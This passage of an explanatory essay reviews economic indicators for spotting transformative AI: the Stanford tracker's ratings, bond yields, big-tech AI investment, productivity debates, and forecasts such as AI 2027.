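If national totals give only a few years' warning, forecasters need data that change sooner. In his report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson expects data on the economic value of machine learning to change first, followed by data on the IT sector, then macroeconomic variables such as TFP and the capital share, and finally GDP and GWP.

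Davidson doesn't say how many years might separate these signals. The order is plausible, because a technology has to grow within its own industry before it can shift national averages. But the earliest data give the most false alarms, since most booming industries never transform the economy. Economists have repeated several of Nordhaus's tests on newer data and looked for signals in bond yields, corporate investment and the price of AI.

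### The Stanford tracker

The Transformation Tracker is the direct successor to Nordhaus's tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab introduced this set of 12 US indicators in 2026 and updates it monthly. The lab keeps three of the six indicators it attributes to Nordhaus: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It drops the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It also leaves out productivity growth that official accounts miss, but plans to add a measure of it later.

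The lab drops the capital-output ratio because the direction it should move is unclear. Machines might pile up before automation raises output much, which would increase the ratio. Later, each machine would produce more and more, which would reduce it. That fall could be large. Ignoring wear and tear, capital's annual growth rate equals the share of output saved divided by the capital-output ratio. If people save 20% of output and the capital stock is worth four years of output, capital grows 5% a year. For it to grow 40% a year with the same saving rate, the stock would have to be worth only half a year of output.

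Unless people save far more, the capital-output ratio has to fall during an explosion. Nordhaus expected it to rise, so he counted its slow decline as evidence against a singularity. Without that test, four of his results are negative and two are positive.

The lab adds growth in output and in labor productivity, along with three less familiar kinds of data:

- **Real interest rates.** These should rise if capital becomes more productive, or if people expect to be much richer and so save less.
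- **Network-adjusted capital shares.** These measure how much of the money spent on a product ends up with owners of capital, counting every supplier. Suppose a computer maker pays 40 cents of each dollar to its owners, 20 cents to its workers and 40 cents for parts. If the income from making the parts is split evenly between owners and workers, capital gets 60 cents in all. At 100%, machines could build more machines with no human labor anywhere in the supply chain.
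- **Energy.** Rapid automation would probably need a lot of power, even if AI systems became much more efficient.

The network-adjusted capital share for electronics should detect a case that Nordhaus's test of the economy-wide capital share could miss. In that case, described by Trammell and Korinek, workers are still needed only to make consumer goods.

The lab's ratings on July 1, 2026 were as follows.

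| Indicator | Rating | Recent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Strong | Continues its long rise |
| Software and R&D as a share of private nonresidential fixed assets | Strong | Continues its long rise |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of private nonresidential equipment | Mild | Back to its level of the early 2000s |
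| Real interest rate on 10-year government bonds | Mild | High, but not clearly outside its historical range |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its average |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
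| Highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral | Near its average |

That makes two strong ratings, four mild and six neutral, and the lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. The ratings for May were two strong, three mild and seven neutral, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note last updated in August. The interest rate has since moved from neutral to mild. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) also finds limited signs of broad transformation in output and employment, with the real effects concentrated in certain parts of the economy.

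Much as in Nordhaus's data, the capital share and the weight of information capital are rising, while productivity growth shows no break.

### How a series earns a strong rating

A series can get a strong rating without having sped up. The lab fits a straight-line trend to each series, usually using data from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far the series normally strays from it. It then simulates many paths for the years after 2019, centered on the trend's level in 2010. If the series' average over the past year is above 80% of the simulated values, the lab calls the evidence mild, and above 95% it calls it strong. An average in the bottom 20% counts as contradictory evidence.

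Because the baseline stays flat after 2010, a series that keeps climbing at its old pace will look more and more unusual. At the rate Nordhaus measured, 0.47 percentage points a year, the capital share would be about 7.5 points above its 2010 level by 2026 without any acceleration. The lab chose this method so that a persistent trend would count as evidence. Both series with strong ratings are continuing long upward trends, the kind of slow movement from which Nordhaus got a date around 2100.

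If all 12 series had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, we would expect two or three to get a positive rating (mild or strong) by chance. Six did, but steady trends account for some of those, and several of the series overlap.

The share for information-processing equipment is more interesting because it fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered. But it was just as high in the early 2000s, and explosive growth did not follow.

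Employment data can show automation in particular jobs before it affects national totals. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows about 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 3.8% a year since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while in the least exposed it has grown by 2.0%. Among workers of all ages, it has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. The youngest group made up only 7.4% of the sample's workers, so even a sharp fall hardly affects the total. Economists dispute the cause. Some attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work, and others find that part of it may have started before ChatGPT.

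### What interest rates can reveal

Bond prices depend on what investors expect, so they could react years before output does. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or expect AI to kill them, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

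In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

The simplest version of the theory sets the real interest rate at

r = ρ + γ × g

where ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

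A jump that large would be impossible to miss, but it assumes that investors are certain. Suppose instead that they see a probability p of explosive growth or extinction before a 30-year bond matures. The bond is still worth as much as before in every future where neither happens, so its yearly yield can rise by at most

−ln(1 − p) / 30

A 10% probability of explosive growth adds at most 0.35 percentage points to rates, and a 50% probability adds at most 2.3. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely, but they can't show whether investors put the chance at 1% or 10%.

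The direction of the effect is also in doubt. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the abstract of a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. In general, a change that makes people richer on average can also make each person's future less certain, and people save more when they are uncertain.

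Markets have moved in the opposite direction from what the simple theory predicts. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay co-written by the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, describes research on 17 releases of major AI models, which found that government bond yields fell on release days. The usual interpretation is that investors lowered their growth expectations, but the essay questions this. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, give another possible reason. Faster growth would shrink government debt relative to GDP and make default less likely, so investors would accept a lower yield. They estimate that this effect could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in US rates.

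The lab's mild rating for interest rates is weak evidence, because rates can rise for reasons unrelated to AI and might not rise much even if investors expected a boom.

### What AI companies are investing

Wachter and Wachter mainly study investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital investment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. At the time of the paper, in June 2026, forecasts for that year were about $755 billion. That would be 2.4% of US GDP, up from 0.6% in 2022, although the companies' figures include spending outside the US.

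Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to pay off. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. They assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year, so investment of $155 billion a year would have maintained a stock of $620 billion. Investment from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, which has to build the larger stock in the first year and replace its losses in the next three. The required rise in productivity is then

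(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The companies are investing as if productivity in the AI sector had risen 2.7-fold. The paper then assumes a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold rise in each of 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps | Assumed probability | Added GDP by 2030 | Average added growth a year, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 8.3% |

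Wachter and Wachter call the last case a "singularity", but its average growth is far below Nordhaus's threshold of 20%. Growth in individual years could be much higher than the average, since most of the growth would come after the later jumps.

Only the factor of 2.7 comes from investment data. The probabilities are assumptions chosen to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. About three quarters of the $2,452 billion used to calculate the 2.7 consists of forecasts for 2026 and estimates for 2027, and none of the five companies had given formal guidance for 2027.

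The investment could also be a mistake. Companies built far too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, and managers may be just as wrong about AI. Each company may also be building for a market that only one or two of them can win. Wachter and Wachter test this by assuming each company expects to be the only survivor, and still get factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This makes it harder to attribute the whole result to competition, but it doesn't rule out a bubble.

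Investment is still a better early signal than interest rates, because companies lose money if they are wrong and the change in investment is too large to be noise. In the same model, with moderate risk aversion, the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point even when AI dominates the economy, so a forecaster watching bonds could miss a boom that was obvious in company accounts.

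### Is AI behind the faster productivity growth?

Productivity growth gave Nordhaus his clearest evidence against a singularity, so evidence that AI was raising it would matter. US productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, according to the AI firm SmarterX's summary of Erik Brynjolfsson's argument that AI's effects were visible in national statistics.

Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, has bet Robert Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029. He has not yet claimed victory. One of his co-authors makes a stronger claim in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, but admits that "probably here" would have been more accurate.

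Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) disagree about the cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they conclude that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity is still small. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The economists expect large and lasting effects later, and they find that AI is already raising prices for memory chips and other data center inputs.

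In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) date the acceleration in labor productivity to after 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and attribute about half of it to making and using software. Industries that produce software make up only about 6% of the economy outside farming, but they contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in TFP growth. These findings give some support to both sides, because information technology does seem to be raising productivity, but generative AI can't have started the trend.

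We can't infer from the timing how much AI contributed in 2025, when many more people were using it. Even if AI caused all of the increase over the previous decade's average, its contribution would be a little over one percentage point. That would be the kind of change Nordhaus looked for, but it would have to continue and grow. The tracker's neutral rating for labor productivity is compatible with a good year, because its baseline usually starts in 1997 and includes the internet boom.

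### Data on AI itself

Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking the rental price of AI capital and the share of income that goes to it, which would get closer to the earliest signals in Davidson's ranking. Together, these measures could help answer Nordhaus's question about substitution. If the price of AI capital halves relative to wages, its income rises by about 19% relative to labor's when the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, and falls by about 13% when the elasticity is 0.8.

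Official statistics make both measures hard to use. When a firm rents AI through the cloud, the rental is recorded as a purchase of services, and much of the capital the firm uses appears in the cloud company's accounts. Official price indexes also understate how quickly the price of AI of a given quality is falling. The paper's trial price index suggests that AI will spread widely in the coming years. Its estimates of substitution are less encouraging. They are consistent with an economy in which firms haven't yet reorganized enough to benefit and tasks that AI can't do still limit output.

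Some forecasters use almost no economic data. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI speeds up research at a leading AI company. This leads to superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and, by the end of that year, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

If AI sped up a company's research that much, the change would probably appear inside the company before it showed up in the Stanford tracker, so the tracker's neutral ratings for productivity don't contradict the scenario. But evidence from a single company would be narrow, and AI's capabilities alone are a weak guide to how fast the economy will grow.

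In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. Yet they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They expect long and variable lags before advances in AI affect economic output, so they think superhuman AI researchers could arrive in 2027 and macroeconomic indicators could still look fairly ordinary for years afterwards.
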